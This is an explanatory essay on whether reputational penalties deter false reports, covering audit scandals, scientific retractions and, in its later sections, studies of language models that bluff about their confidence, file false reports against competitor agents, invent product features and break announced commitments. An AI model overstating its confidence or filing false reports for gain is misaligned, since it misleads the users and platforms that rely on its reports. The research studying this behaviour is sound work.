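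EY's position in the German market has weakened but not collapsed. University of Hamburg's *Market structure of the German auditing market* (2025) summarises a study of audit firms' reports for 2023 and 2024. KPMG overtook EY for the first time in eleven years, mainly because EY earned much less from services other than auditing. EY, KPMG and PwC each lost a few audit engagements but still increased their total revenue. The ban kept EY from competing for new listed clients during part of this period, so its losses only partly reflect reduced trust. When it dropped its appeal, EY hoped to win back large German companies from 2026, when the ban was due to expire.

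### The firm and the partner who signs

These losses should be large enough to keep an audit firm from risking its reputation for one client. ChuoAoyama lost 23 percent of its clients. If exposure permanently cut a firm's income by that share, the largest yearly gain the firm would refuse would fall from 37 percent of v to about 8 percent, under the earlier assumptions of a one-in-three chance of exposure, a two-year lag and an r of 0.1. For a firm with 469 clients, that is still the income from nearly 40 average clients.

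Yet three of ChuoAoyama's auditors admitted helping with the fraud, which surprised others in the firm. Ehrmann and Prinz's explanation is that decisions are made by a local partner who deals with the client's managers, whereas reputation theory usually treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker. A partner who depends on one client benefits from keeping it by not looking too closely, while the damage to the firm's name mostly hurts his colleagues.

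Suppose a client provides half of a partner's income, which he will lose if he refuses to sign. Even if exposure would end his career, a one-in-three chance of being exposed after two years costs him only 27 percent of the value of his future income, while refusing costs him 50 percent. He therefore signs, and would refuse only if the client provided less than 27 percent of his income. If he plans to retire within two years, the threat of losing future trust does not deter him at all.

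An exposed fraud often doesn't end an auditor's career. After Andersen collapsed, three of the four remaining large audit firms hired most of its partners and employees, and the next-largest competitor, Grant Thornton, took on 60 partners and 500 staff. Experienced auditors were scarce, and Ehrmann and Prinz conclude that the crisis did little harm to personal reputations. But most of these people had never worked on Enron's accounts, so their quick rehiring doesn't show how employers treat a partner who signed off on false accounts.

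The Waste Management case is more direct evidence because the SEC identified the partners. It fined three of them between $30,000 and $50,000 and barred them from practising before it for at least three to five years. It suspended a fourth for improper professional conduct. By the time the SEC announced the sanctions, Andersen had promoted him to a senior post in risk management, where his duties included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits.

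However, McKenna and colleagues cite a 2016 study by He, Pittman and Rui in which partners suffered reputational and financial losses after an audit failure at their firm, even though they had no part in it. Such losses give partners a reason to watch each other's work, but the penalty can fall on people who did nothing wrong, while a guilty partner may already have retired.

A single office of an audit firm can also have its own reputation. McKenna and colleagues cite several studies, including Swanquist and Whited (2015), of auditors who lose clients when restatements are concentrated in particular offices or under particular partners. The losses may be limited, though. CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?* describes a study by Zhao Meiling, Cheng Mei and Paul Michas of US-listed companies whose audit office's reputation had been damaged. Around 90 percent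 stayed with the office, largely because changing auditors is expensive and risky.

Whether losing 10 percent of clients is serious depends on how many an office loses in a normal year. It would be a heavy loss in Japan, where large audit firms rarely lose more than 1 or 2 percent, but much lighter where companies change auditors often.

The clients that stayed also published 5 to 10 percent more forecasts of their own results, while those that switched did not. Shareholders seem to have responded well, since the extra forecasts offset some or all of the damage to share prices. The clients thus restored some of investors' trust themselves, and had less reason to leave the auditor that had damaged it.

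### Why an auditor may stay silent about an old fraud

Suppose an audit firm approves a company's accounts in good faith and learns a year later that they were false. The firm loses investors' trust immediately if it speaks up, but only if someone else exposes the fraud if it stays silent. With a one-in-three chance of exposure after two years, the expected loss from silence, after discounting for the delay, is 27 percent of the loss from exposure today. An auditor that cares only about future trust will therefore come forward only if admitting the error loses it no more than 27 percent of the trust it would lose if someone else caught it. The fees it would lose from the client make silence even more attractive.

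Investors do not seem that forgiving. EY brought the Wirecard fraud into the open by refusing to approve the company's accounts, but shareholders immediately asked why it had approved the earlier ones and began to sue. KPMG exposed the gap in ComROAD's records by asking questions, yet KPMG's other clients lost value and some left. KPMG resigned without an explanation, which is at least what one would expect from an auditor in this position.

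An auditor's silence becomes harder to break over time, because each new set of false accounts adds to what the auditor would have to explain. The law can discourage this silence. In Germany, an auditor who knowingly approves false accounts risks up to three years in prison, and the audit firm loses the €4 million cap on its liability. Neither penalty applies to an innocent mistake, so an auditor who has just discovered one has a strong legal reason not to sign again. This deterrent depends on proving what the auditor knew, which German prosecutors and regulators find difficult.

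### What share prices cannot show about deterrence

Most of these studies support the claim that a publicised failure harms an audit firm, but some do not. Skinner and Srinivasan report that Lennox found clients generally stayed after British audit failures from 1987 to 1994. The losses also come years after the faulty audits. The SEC punished Andersen in 2001 for audit reports that went back to 1992. ChuoAoyama's clients left about six years after Kanebo's first false accounts, and EY was banned about eight years after it approved the first accounts over which investors are suing. If r is 0.1, a loss eight years away counts 45 percent as much as an immediate one.

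An event study measures how much investors revise their opinion when they hear the news. If they already partly expected it, the price moves little, even if the auditor's reputation has been falling for years. Scandals that unfold slowly in the press, as those at ComROAD and Kanebo did, are especially hard to measure this way.

This evidence also comes from cases in which deterrence failed. A partner deciding whether to sign has to weigh the chance that anyone will find the fraud, how long that will take and how much of the loss he will bear. The fall in clients' share prices on the day of discovery doesn't measure any of these. Researchers also can't observe the false accounts that auditors refused to approve because they feared for their reputations, so the penalty they see in the failed cases could be the same whether it deters many frauds or few.

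A more direct test would compare how often auditors approve false accounts when they have more or less reputation to lose. Ehrmann and Prinz cite a 1997 study by Gerrety and Lehn in which fraud did not depend on the audit firm's reputation. This is evidence against strong deterrence, but it also has a weakness, because companies choose their auditors. Managers who plan to falsify their accounts gain more from a respected auditor's signature than from an unknown one's. If they therefore seek out respected firms, those firms could turn away more frauds than their competitors and still end up with just as many.

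## What retracted papers cost their authors

Regulators often struggle to prove what an auditor knew about false accounts. Journals face the same difficulty with false papers, but they usually publish a reason when they issue a *retraction*, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Many notices distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct, such as inventing data, so researchers can check whether scientists punish misconduct more than error.

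Here the author is the reporter, and the receivers are other scientists, who decide whether to build on work that no one has repeated yet. The value of trust, v, includes jobs, grants and other scientists' attention. Most studies measure only the attention, by counting citations.

### From publication to retraction

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026. At seven of the ten publishers, the median time from publication to retraction was between 1.3 and 2.6 years.

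| Publisher | Median lag in years | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 0.1 | 18 |
| ACM | 0.5 | 6 |
| Hindawi | 1.3 | 320 |
| Elsevier | 1.5 | 4 |
| Springer Nature | 1.8 | 9 |
| Wiley | 2.6 | 6 |
| PLoS | 4.3 | 27 |

Lags also vary widely within a publisher. At SAGE, the median lag is 2.2 years, with a standard deviation of 4.1 years. IEEE, an engineering society, appears to retract papers exceptionally fast, but almost all of its retractions are of conference papers. It gave little or no explanation for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions, so its notices do little to help readers tell error from misconduct.

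Misconduct takes longer to correct than mistakes. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies that found average lags of 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 months for mistakes. People who invent data try to hide it, and journals may also need longer to establish intent than to confirm an error.

### How few unsound papers journals retract

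The ten publishers retracted about 11 of every 10,000 papers. Without Hindawi and IOS Press, which both withdrew papers in bulk, the figure is about 8.

These rates depend heavily on how hard a publisher looks for problems. Hindawi's retractions surged in 2022 and 2023, around the time Wiley bought it. Oppenlaender links the surge to investigations of *paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. ACM, a computing society, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". It has no recorded retractions before 2020, and nearly all of its 354 come from two conferences whose papers it withdrew in 2021. It also keeps an archive of removed papers that outsiders cannot inspect. The Scientist reports that the main public database of retractions now has more than 64,000 entries, and that some researchers think its growth reflects more effort to correct the literature rather than worse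 science.

Nobody has a good count of unsound papers. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which researchers guessed that 17 percent of their peers had falsified work, but a guess about other people's conduct is weak evidence. Retraction Watch (2026) links to a report that half of social science research doesn't replicate. A repeat of a study can give a different result because of chance or a change in method, so a failed replication doesn't show that the original paper was false, let alone that its authors lied.

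Even a low estimate of how many papers are unsound implies that journals miss most of them. If 2 percent of papers are seriously unsound and journals never retract a sound one, the detection probability q is about 5 percent. Assume a two-year lag, an r of 0.1 and a single chance of discovery. An author who would lose all trust if caught would then refuse to publish false papers only if the yearly gain from them were below about 5 percent of v. The limit for auditors was 37 percent. The true q could be higher for fraud than for honest error if critics look harder at suspicious work, or lower because fraudulent authors conceal what they did.

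Once a journal catches an author, others often go back through the rest of that author's work. Oppenlaender counts 13 people with at least 50 retractions each, led by Joachim Boldt with 129. In such cases one discovery can expose many papers, but someone can also publish many false papers before being caught.

### What happens to an author's earlier work

Lu and colleagues tested whether a retraction makes scientists trust an author's other papers less. They took 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had no other retractions, and found 45,039 earlier papers by those authors. Because none of these earlier papers had been retracted, a fall in their citations suggests that readers trusted the author less.

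Citations to most papers fall with age, so Lu and colleagues compared each earlier paper with similar ones. They searched a database of 26 million articles for papers from the same field and year with nearly the same citations in every year before the retraction. They kept the two closest matches, one cited slightly more on average and one slightly less. For about two thirds of the earlier papers, the average of the two matches' citations equaled the earlier paper's exactly, and the main results use only those papers.

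When someone other than the authors reported the problem, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 percent relative to the matches. The loss was 4.7 percent in the first two years and 12.5 percent after five years or more. It extended to papers published up to ten years before the retraction.

These losses are small for each paper but add up over a career. The retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. An author's earlier papers, about 26 on average, together lost another 2.36 a year, which rose to 5.39 after five years. The losses peak seven years or more after publication, so they deter less than their size suggests. Part of the fall may also come from authors giving up research and no longer citing or promoting their own papers, rather than from lost trust.

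Lu and colleagues found that authors who reported the problem themselves, as happened in 22 percent of cases, had no significant loss of citations to their earlier work. The retracted papers lost over 80 percent of their citations in the long run, regardless of who reported the problem.

### Whether scientists forgive honest error

Readers may forgive researchers who report their own papers because the errors were honest mistakes, rather than because the researchers owned up. People who report their own papers have mostly made mistakes, and few are likely to confess to inventing data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported errors may have been more innocent or easier to explain.

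In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) compared scientists who had a retraction with similar scientists who did not, and found that citations to the retracted scientists' earlier work fell by about 10 percent. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones after misconduct, but the study found no such difference after honest mistakes.

This fits the models in which receivers learn about a reporter's type. Proof of fraud destroys readers' confidence in any scientist, so the most trusted scientists lose the most. An honest mistake reveals much less, because careful scientists make mistakes too.

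Separating the causes also protects honest reporters. In the earlier example with q = 0.4, p = 0.1 and a bribe of half the fee, false alarms limited an honest adviser's best average payoff to 0.83. Suppose an investigation then cleared nine in ten flagged honest advisers but only one in four flagged liars. The false-alarm probability p would fall to 0.01 and the detection probability q to 0.3, and the honest adviser's best average payoff would rise to 0.98. But if the investigation took another year, advisers would need to be more patient to stay honest. Journals face the same trade-off when they wait to find out who did what.

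The largest recorded losses follow an official finding of misconduct. The US Office of Research Integrity investigates misconduct in federally funded health research. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* reports that the publication output of researchers it censured fell by a median of 92 percent. Their funding also fell sharply. A scientist can hardly run a laboratory without funding, so the drop in output reflects both official sanctions and lost trust, and we can't tell from this figure how much either would reduce output alone.

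Scientists also seem to wait for an official signal, as ChuoAoyama's clients did. *Self-correction in science* finds that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, whereas studies of failed replications find little or no effect on citations. Failed replications are weaker evidence, but they can be the only warning readers get before a journal acts. Many readers miss even the retraction. Earlier research that Lu and colleagues cite suggests that researchers still accept the original claims in at least half of later citations to retracted papers.

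### Who takes the blame in a team

Most papers have several authors, and readers often can't tell which of them was at fault. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that a retraction did little harm to citations of eminent coauthors' earlier work. Less eminent coauthors lost substantially more citations, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

Readers could produce this pattern just by making sensible inferences. Suppose they think a famous professor has a 5 percent chance of being careless and her junior colleague a 20 percent chance, and that a paper goes wrong only if at least one of them is careless. After a retraction, the probability that the junior colleague is careless rises to 83 percent, but the professor's rises only to 21 percent. If two junior scientists had written the paper together, the probability would be 56 percent for each. An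 innocent junior author therefore loses more reputation when the coauthor is trusted.

This seems to contradict the finding that eminent scientists lose more after misconduct. The difference may lie in what readers know. In a publicised fraud, readers often learn who was responsible, so an eminent culprit cannot shift the blame to coauthors. If the retraction notice names nobody, readers judge each author by what they already believed about them.

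This matters most for deterrence when the eminent author is tempted to cheat. If a junior colleague will take most of the blame, the eminent author has less to fear from discovery. The junior colleague has a reason to check the eminent author's work but little power to insist on doing so.

### Leaving research

Citations can't show whether an author still has a career. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) follows researchers who had a paper retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding bulk retractions and people with more than one retraction. Of those who eventually stopped publishing, 45.9 percent did so in the year of the retraction or the year before.

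That percentage is weak evidence that retractions cause authors to leave. It leaves out everyone who was still publishing in 2020, and many students publish one paper and then take a job elsewhere. If a journal retracts such a paper within a year, its author appears to have left because of the retraction. Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with scientists who had none. The matched scientists had the same gender, field and rank of institution, and similar numbers of papers and collaborators up to the year of the retracted paper. The authors with a retraction still stopped publishing earlier than their matches.

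The gap was wider when a retraction attracted more attention in the news and on social media, but 64 percent of retracted papers never attracted any. Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely to leave than experienced ones. Authors also left more often after retractions for misconduct or plagiarism than after retractions for mistakes, though Memon and colleagues did not use matched authors for that comparison.

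Authors who stayed in research after a retraction kept and gained more collaborators than similar scientists without one, although the collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive. This comparison excludes authors who left, and they may include those whom colleagues shunned most. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, likewise found little change in the networks of authors with retractions compared with coauthors who had none. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found no change in how much coauthors of retracted papers collaborated.

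A scientist can also have a paper retracted and still be highly successful. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* reports that 2.8 percent of the most-cited scientists in the United States had at least one retracted paper, as did 8.2 percent in China and 9.2 percent in India. People who publish hundreds of papers are more likely to coauthor a bad one, so these figures don't show that retractions are harmless. But permanent exclusion after one flag, the penalty in the basic reporting game, is clearly not the rule in science.

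### Whether it pays to correct a mistake

An author who finds an error in her own paper can report it or hope that nobody else notices. Judging roughly from the citation figures, if she reports it, she loses the 2.88 citations a year that the retracted paper would have earned. If she says nothing and someone else exposes it, she also loses 2.36 a year from her earlier work, or 5.24 in all. With a two-year lag and an r of 0.1, she loses less by reporting the error only if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 67 percent. With the larger loss on earlier work after five years, that threshold falls to about 43 percent.

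Journals retract so few papers that most authors could reasonably expect a much lower chance than that. Forgiveness can't make up the difference, because even a perfectly forgiving audience should stop citing a false result. An author who cares only about citations would therefore usually stay silent. Those who report their own errors probably do so because they care about the truth or expect others to build on the result and find the mistake.

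Correcting a paper also takes work. Gewin reports that the plant scientist Pamela Ronald spent 18 months testing and retesting before she was certain she had to retract two prominent papers on disease resistance in rice. Ronald worried about the effect on her lab members and about other scientists who might waste time on faulty results.

Authors can't always choose how a journal responds to their mistakes. The Publication Plan (2017) describes interviews by Daniele Fanelli with 14 authors who had retracted papers because of honest mistakes. Most had wanted to publish a correction, but the journal decided to retract. They reported no harm to their careers, but 14 people who agreed to an interview may have had better experiences than most. Fanelli thinks the media's focus on fraud leads researchers to underestimate how forgiving their colleagues are. If he is right, some authors stay silent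 about mistakes because they fear a penalty they would not face.

Some institutions are trying to reduce that fear. Cancer Research UK (2025) describes an institute in Scotland that encourages its scientists to report their own errors and tries to resolve them without blame. This should help most with honest mistakes. It could also give someone who invented data a reason to report a "mistake" before a critic exposes the paper. Readers can therefore safely forgive self-reported errors only if somebody still checks how they happened.

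## Experiments with language models as reporters

A journal has to work out what an author knew in order to tell fraud from honest error. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by telling the model the truth and then asking it to report. If the report differs from what the model was told, it is a false report rather than a mistake about the facts. Researchers can also set what the model gains by being believed and how much its future reputation counts.

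### An agent paid for being believed

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti model an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is before she decides whether to give it a task. A completed task is worth 1 to her. She can always complete it herself, but the effort reduces her gain by 0.50. If she delegates it, she pays the agent 0.10 even if it fails, so she should delegate only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. The agent succeeds at 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. It knows whether a task is easy or hard, and reports high or low confidence.

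The agent earns its fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates, whereas the adviser's clients learn how sales turned out whether or not they acted on the adviser's forecast. If the agent admits that a task is hard and the user therefore doesn't delegate it, the agent loses the fee but also keeps a likely failure off its record.

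The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic. A strategic agent reports whatever gives it the highest payoff. An able agent faces easy tasks 80 percent of the time, and a less able one 20 percent of the time. The user and the agent play two rounds, and she updates her beliefs about its honesty and ability after the first.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

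Suppose the user expected every agent to report honestly. She would then take high confidence as proof of an easy task, and since even easy tasks sometimes fail, she would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose none of her trust if the task failed. The claim would even make the agent seem more able. If she had thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was able, a report of high confidence would raise this to 80 percent, while an honest report of low confidence would lower it to 20 percent. Agents with hard tasks would gain by lying, so she would be wrong to expect honesty.

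As in Benabou and Laroque's model, lies are mistaken for honest errors. The result also depends on the user acting only on her current beliefs about the agent, and on the game ending after two rounds. In a game with no fixed end, users could drop an agent after some failures, even while believing it honest, to deter lying, as the adviser's clients do. But they might not be willing to do this. An able agent succeeds at 71 percent of all its tasks, so a user who knew it was able would do better to delegate every task to it than to drop it.

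A strategic agent bluffs when it claims high confidence on a hard task, and how often it should bluff depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, its reputation is *robust* and it should always bluff. If one failure would end the user's trust, its reputation is *fragile*, and it has to weigh the current fee against an 85 percent chance of losing the next one.

The prompts divide the weight between the current fee and the next round's fee. If the second round stands for the agent's whole future, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, its weight corresponds to the δ used so far. An agent with a fragile reputation should then always bluff if 1 − δ is greater than 0.85δ, which means δ is below about 0.54. A more patient agent should bluff only sometimes, at a rate that depends on the user's beliefs but not on δ. Above that threshold, greater patience changes only how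 often the user forgives a failure.

### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play the agent. They tested it in 100 situations, which combined five levels of the user's belief that the agent is honest, five levels of her belief that it is able, and four discount factors. In each situation, the model reported 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard one. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, but also described it as strategic and instructed it to maximise its payoff.

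The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of the easy tasks, so it almost never understated its confidence. The table compares its bluffing with the equilibrium for the 16 combinations of beliefs in which the user would delegate after a report of high confidence even if every strategic agent bluffed.

| Discount factor δ | Robust reputation, observed | Robust reputation, predicted | Fragile reputation, observed | Fragile reputation, predicted |
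|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

When its reputation was fragile, the model bluffed at a fairly steady rate at the three higher values of δ and more often at the lowest, which is roughly the predicted response to short-sightedness. But it responded the same way when its reputation was robust, even though a failure would then have had no consequences for it. Only one tested value of δ was below 0.54, so the experiment shows that bluffing increased somewhere between 0.55 and 0.35, but not exactly where.

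The model also had to state what it expected to earn from each report. When the two totals differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95 percent of the time. Its estimates were too low, however, which partly explains its restraint. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. When its reputation was robust and the next fee was guaranteed, it valued that fee at less than half its true amount.

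Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. Knowing how often strategic agents bluff would not help her much, because 71 percent of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. But about two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the calculation assumes that every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, so the loss in that round is a prediction from the theory rather than an experimental measurement.

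### Real questions instead of stated probabilities

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, and once as an agent in the first round of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
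| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Most of the increase came from a fall in accuracy of about 6 points, while confidence rose by less than 4. Arghal and colleagues could not explain the fall in accuracy, so the wider gap is not a good measure of dishonesty. A user could also learn much less from the confidence levels reported in the game about which answers were right, and this is stronger evidence. Of those confidence levels, 56 percent were exactly 100 percent.

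The model was also less than 60 percent confident in some answers when asked plainly. In the game, it claimed at least 60 percent confidence on 65 percent of these questions, close to the 62 percent bluffing rate in the first experiment under the same style of prompt. The model inflated its reports even though nobody had told it the odds, but some of those answers would probably have received higher confidence on a second asking anyway, because the researchers chose them for their low first ratings.

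### Agents that report each other

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) study agents that can report their competitors for breaking rules. The simulations cover marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents are good and half are bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by instructing them to win at all costs, and others by training them further on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice.

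If every report removes its target, a false report is an easy way to get rid of a competitor. The agents trained on harmful material used reports this way without being told to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because everyone who shares a lake benefits when a competitor who overfishes is removed.

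Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports before removing anyone, and gave each reporter a reliability score. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f invalid, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and a check takes place only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while one with a poor record needs others to report the same target or has to report it again.

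An agent can keep a positive score under this rule by mixing true and false reports. Its score settles at 0.5 if half of its reports are false, and at a third if two thirds are false. Counting each false report three times lowers the score of 0.5 to 0.25, but the agent can still keep that score indefinitely. Ye and Steinhardt therefore also increase the penalty with each false report, so that the first counts three times, the second six times and the third nine times. The table applies the three rules to an agent that cheats and to an honest agent that makes mistakes.

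| Reporter's record | Equal weights | False reports count three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reports, half false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 reports, half false | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 20 reports, 10% mistaken | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 100 reports, 10% mistaken | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Escalating penalties prevent a cheat from recovering, but they also eventually ruin honest reporters, because credit for true reports builds at a steady rate while the penalties for mistakes keep growing. The simulations last only 15 rounds, which is probably too short for this to matter. Over a longer career, old mistakes would have to be forgiven, which would also give cheats another chance.

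Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by how many bad agents each one removed for a given number of good agents removed. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed anyone whose report failed a check, came first in five combinations, mostly where the prompts encouraged bad agents to file false reports. In one combination it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents also made mistaken reports and a single failed check was enough to remove them permanently.

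These comparisons show how well a platform can sort reporters by their records, as long as a removed agent cannot return under a new identity. They do not show that the threat of a lower score makes an agent more honest.

### Noisy complaints and a reminder

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that threat. In its experiments, language models write product listings and compete for buyers over six rounds. The platform cannot check the listings and relies on complaints, some of which come from buyers who were not misled. More complaints lower a seller's rating, which reduces its sales.

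When the platform penalised every complaint heavily, honest sellers kept only 91 percent of their sales. They kept all their sales when the platform ignored complaint rates below about 7.5 percent, slightly above the rate an honest seller would normally have. When Yang and colleagues told models to lie just enough to stay within this tolerance, the models lied far too much and their ratings collapsed, but a seller that calculated correctly could lie this much without any penalty.

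The penalty alone hardly changed how often the four models invented product features. They became more honest only when the program also inserted a note after each drop in their rating, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. When the program kept the note in place after the first drop, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

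Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because sellers that could lie without losing sales went on lying. But those sellers never saw the note, since their ratings never fell. When the researchers showed it in every round, sellers became more honest even where lying did not reduce sales. The note therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in honesty, and the penalty mainly determined when the note appeared. Honesty also changed little when every prompt stated that lies would lower the rating and then sales. The models often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

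### What researchers have not yet varied

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the delay or error rate of checks while language models can gain from false reports. Yang and colleagues vary the quality of complaints, but only in a calculation for a perfectly rational liar, where the share of misled buyers rises from 2.3 to 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

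*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) compares immediate checks with checks that arrive five steps late. Three agents discuss factual questions with four others that always give wrong answers, and the experiment measures whether the errors spread. No agent gains by lying, so the experiment cannot show whether late checks make lying more attractive.

Immediate and accurate information does not guarantee honesty either. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played games of ten rounds. In each round, the models announced what they would do, chose their actions, and then saw what everyone had announced and done. They broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

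In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, only 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent in every round. Llama 4 Maverick also broke nearly all of its announcements, but it announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. A high rate of broken announcements therefore does not always mean that models are exploiting each other.

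### A discount factor in a prompt

In the basic reporting game, δ describes how much the reporter cares about the future. *The Confidence Game* gives the model δ as a number in the prompt and instructs it to maximise a weighted total, so the experiment measures how well the model follows that instruction. A model loses nothing when a real user stops delegating to it, unless its training has made it act as though future use mattered.

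Other experiments also describe future rounds in words. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tells models the probability of another round and then uses random draws to decide when the game ends. *CoopEval* (2026) states such a probability but does not end the game at random, because random endings would make the results more variable. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), earlier evidence suggests that GPT-4 does not respond to changes in the probability of another round, although this probability strongly affects how much people cooperate.

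The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the incentives. Arghal and colleagues repeated their first experiment with other versions of the prompt. In the five versions for which they report bluffing rates, the model bluffed on between 56 and 86 percent of hard tasks. The 68 percent loss comes from the version with the least bluffing, and the largest loss in any version was 85 percent.

Small changes to the prompt also altered what the model responded to. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model bluffed about 10 percentage points more at the lowest δ than at the highest, and the user's belief in its honesty made almost no difference. When the prompt also asked it to predict what the user would do, the effect of δ nearly disappeared, but the model bluffed 41 percentage points more when the user was most confident of its honesty than when she was least confident. A threshold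 for δ estimated from one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model under another prompt.

Ye and Steinhardt's specially trained agents also had a competitive goal in their prompts, such as maximizing engagement. But nobody told them to misuse reports, and their extra training had nothing to do with reporting, so their false reports are better evidence of what a model might do without being told that honesty is optional. A closer test of reputational discipline would train models on rewards that depend on being believed, and vary how late and how reliably their lies are detected. Researchers could then measure the models' honesty when the prompt mentions neither payoffs nor the future.

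## How slowly AI claims are checked, and who bears the penalty

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the truth when the model made its report. With real claims by and about AI systems, someone has to find out the truth, which has taken from a day to more than a year. Most of the false claims below seem to have been honest mistakes. They show how long a similar lie could have gone unnoticed, but not how often anyone lied.

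### Code

If a model claims to have fixed a bug, someone can check within minutes by running the program, provided the tests are good. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers use to measure how well their models write code. A model solves a problem if its code passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts screened out problems with unfair tests.

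In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct code, for instance because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

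The benchmark also had the opposite flaw, because a pass didn't always show that a model could fix a bug it had never seen. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Each test took minutes to run, but it took 18 months to establish how unreliable the tests were. By then, developers routinely reported these scores when they announced new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited as well. The pass rate of leading models on that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

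### Proofs and studies

Mathematical proofs take longer to check than code, because an expert usually has to read them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* describes First Proof, a challenge in which 11 mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in February 2026. OpenAI shared its model's attempts on February 14. Six days later, it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five were probably correct and several were still under review. One that the company had first thought correct was wrong.

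On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its result. OpenAI revised 14 others. The company said its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

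Seven weeks later, nobody had verified one of the more important results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that the result simplified his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. He is in the receiver's position because the result affects his work before anyone has verified it.

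Such delays may grow, because models now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. If specialists could check ten manuscripts a week, the last of the 722 would wait about 17 months. Famous problems get attention first. 72news.ru also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that researchers verified it the following week. If that second-hand report is right, the delay depends mostly on how many experts want to check the proof.

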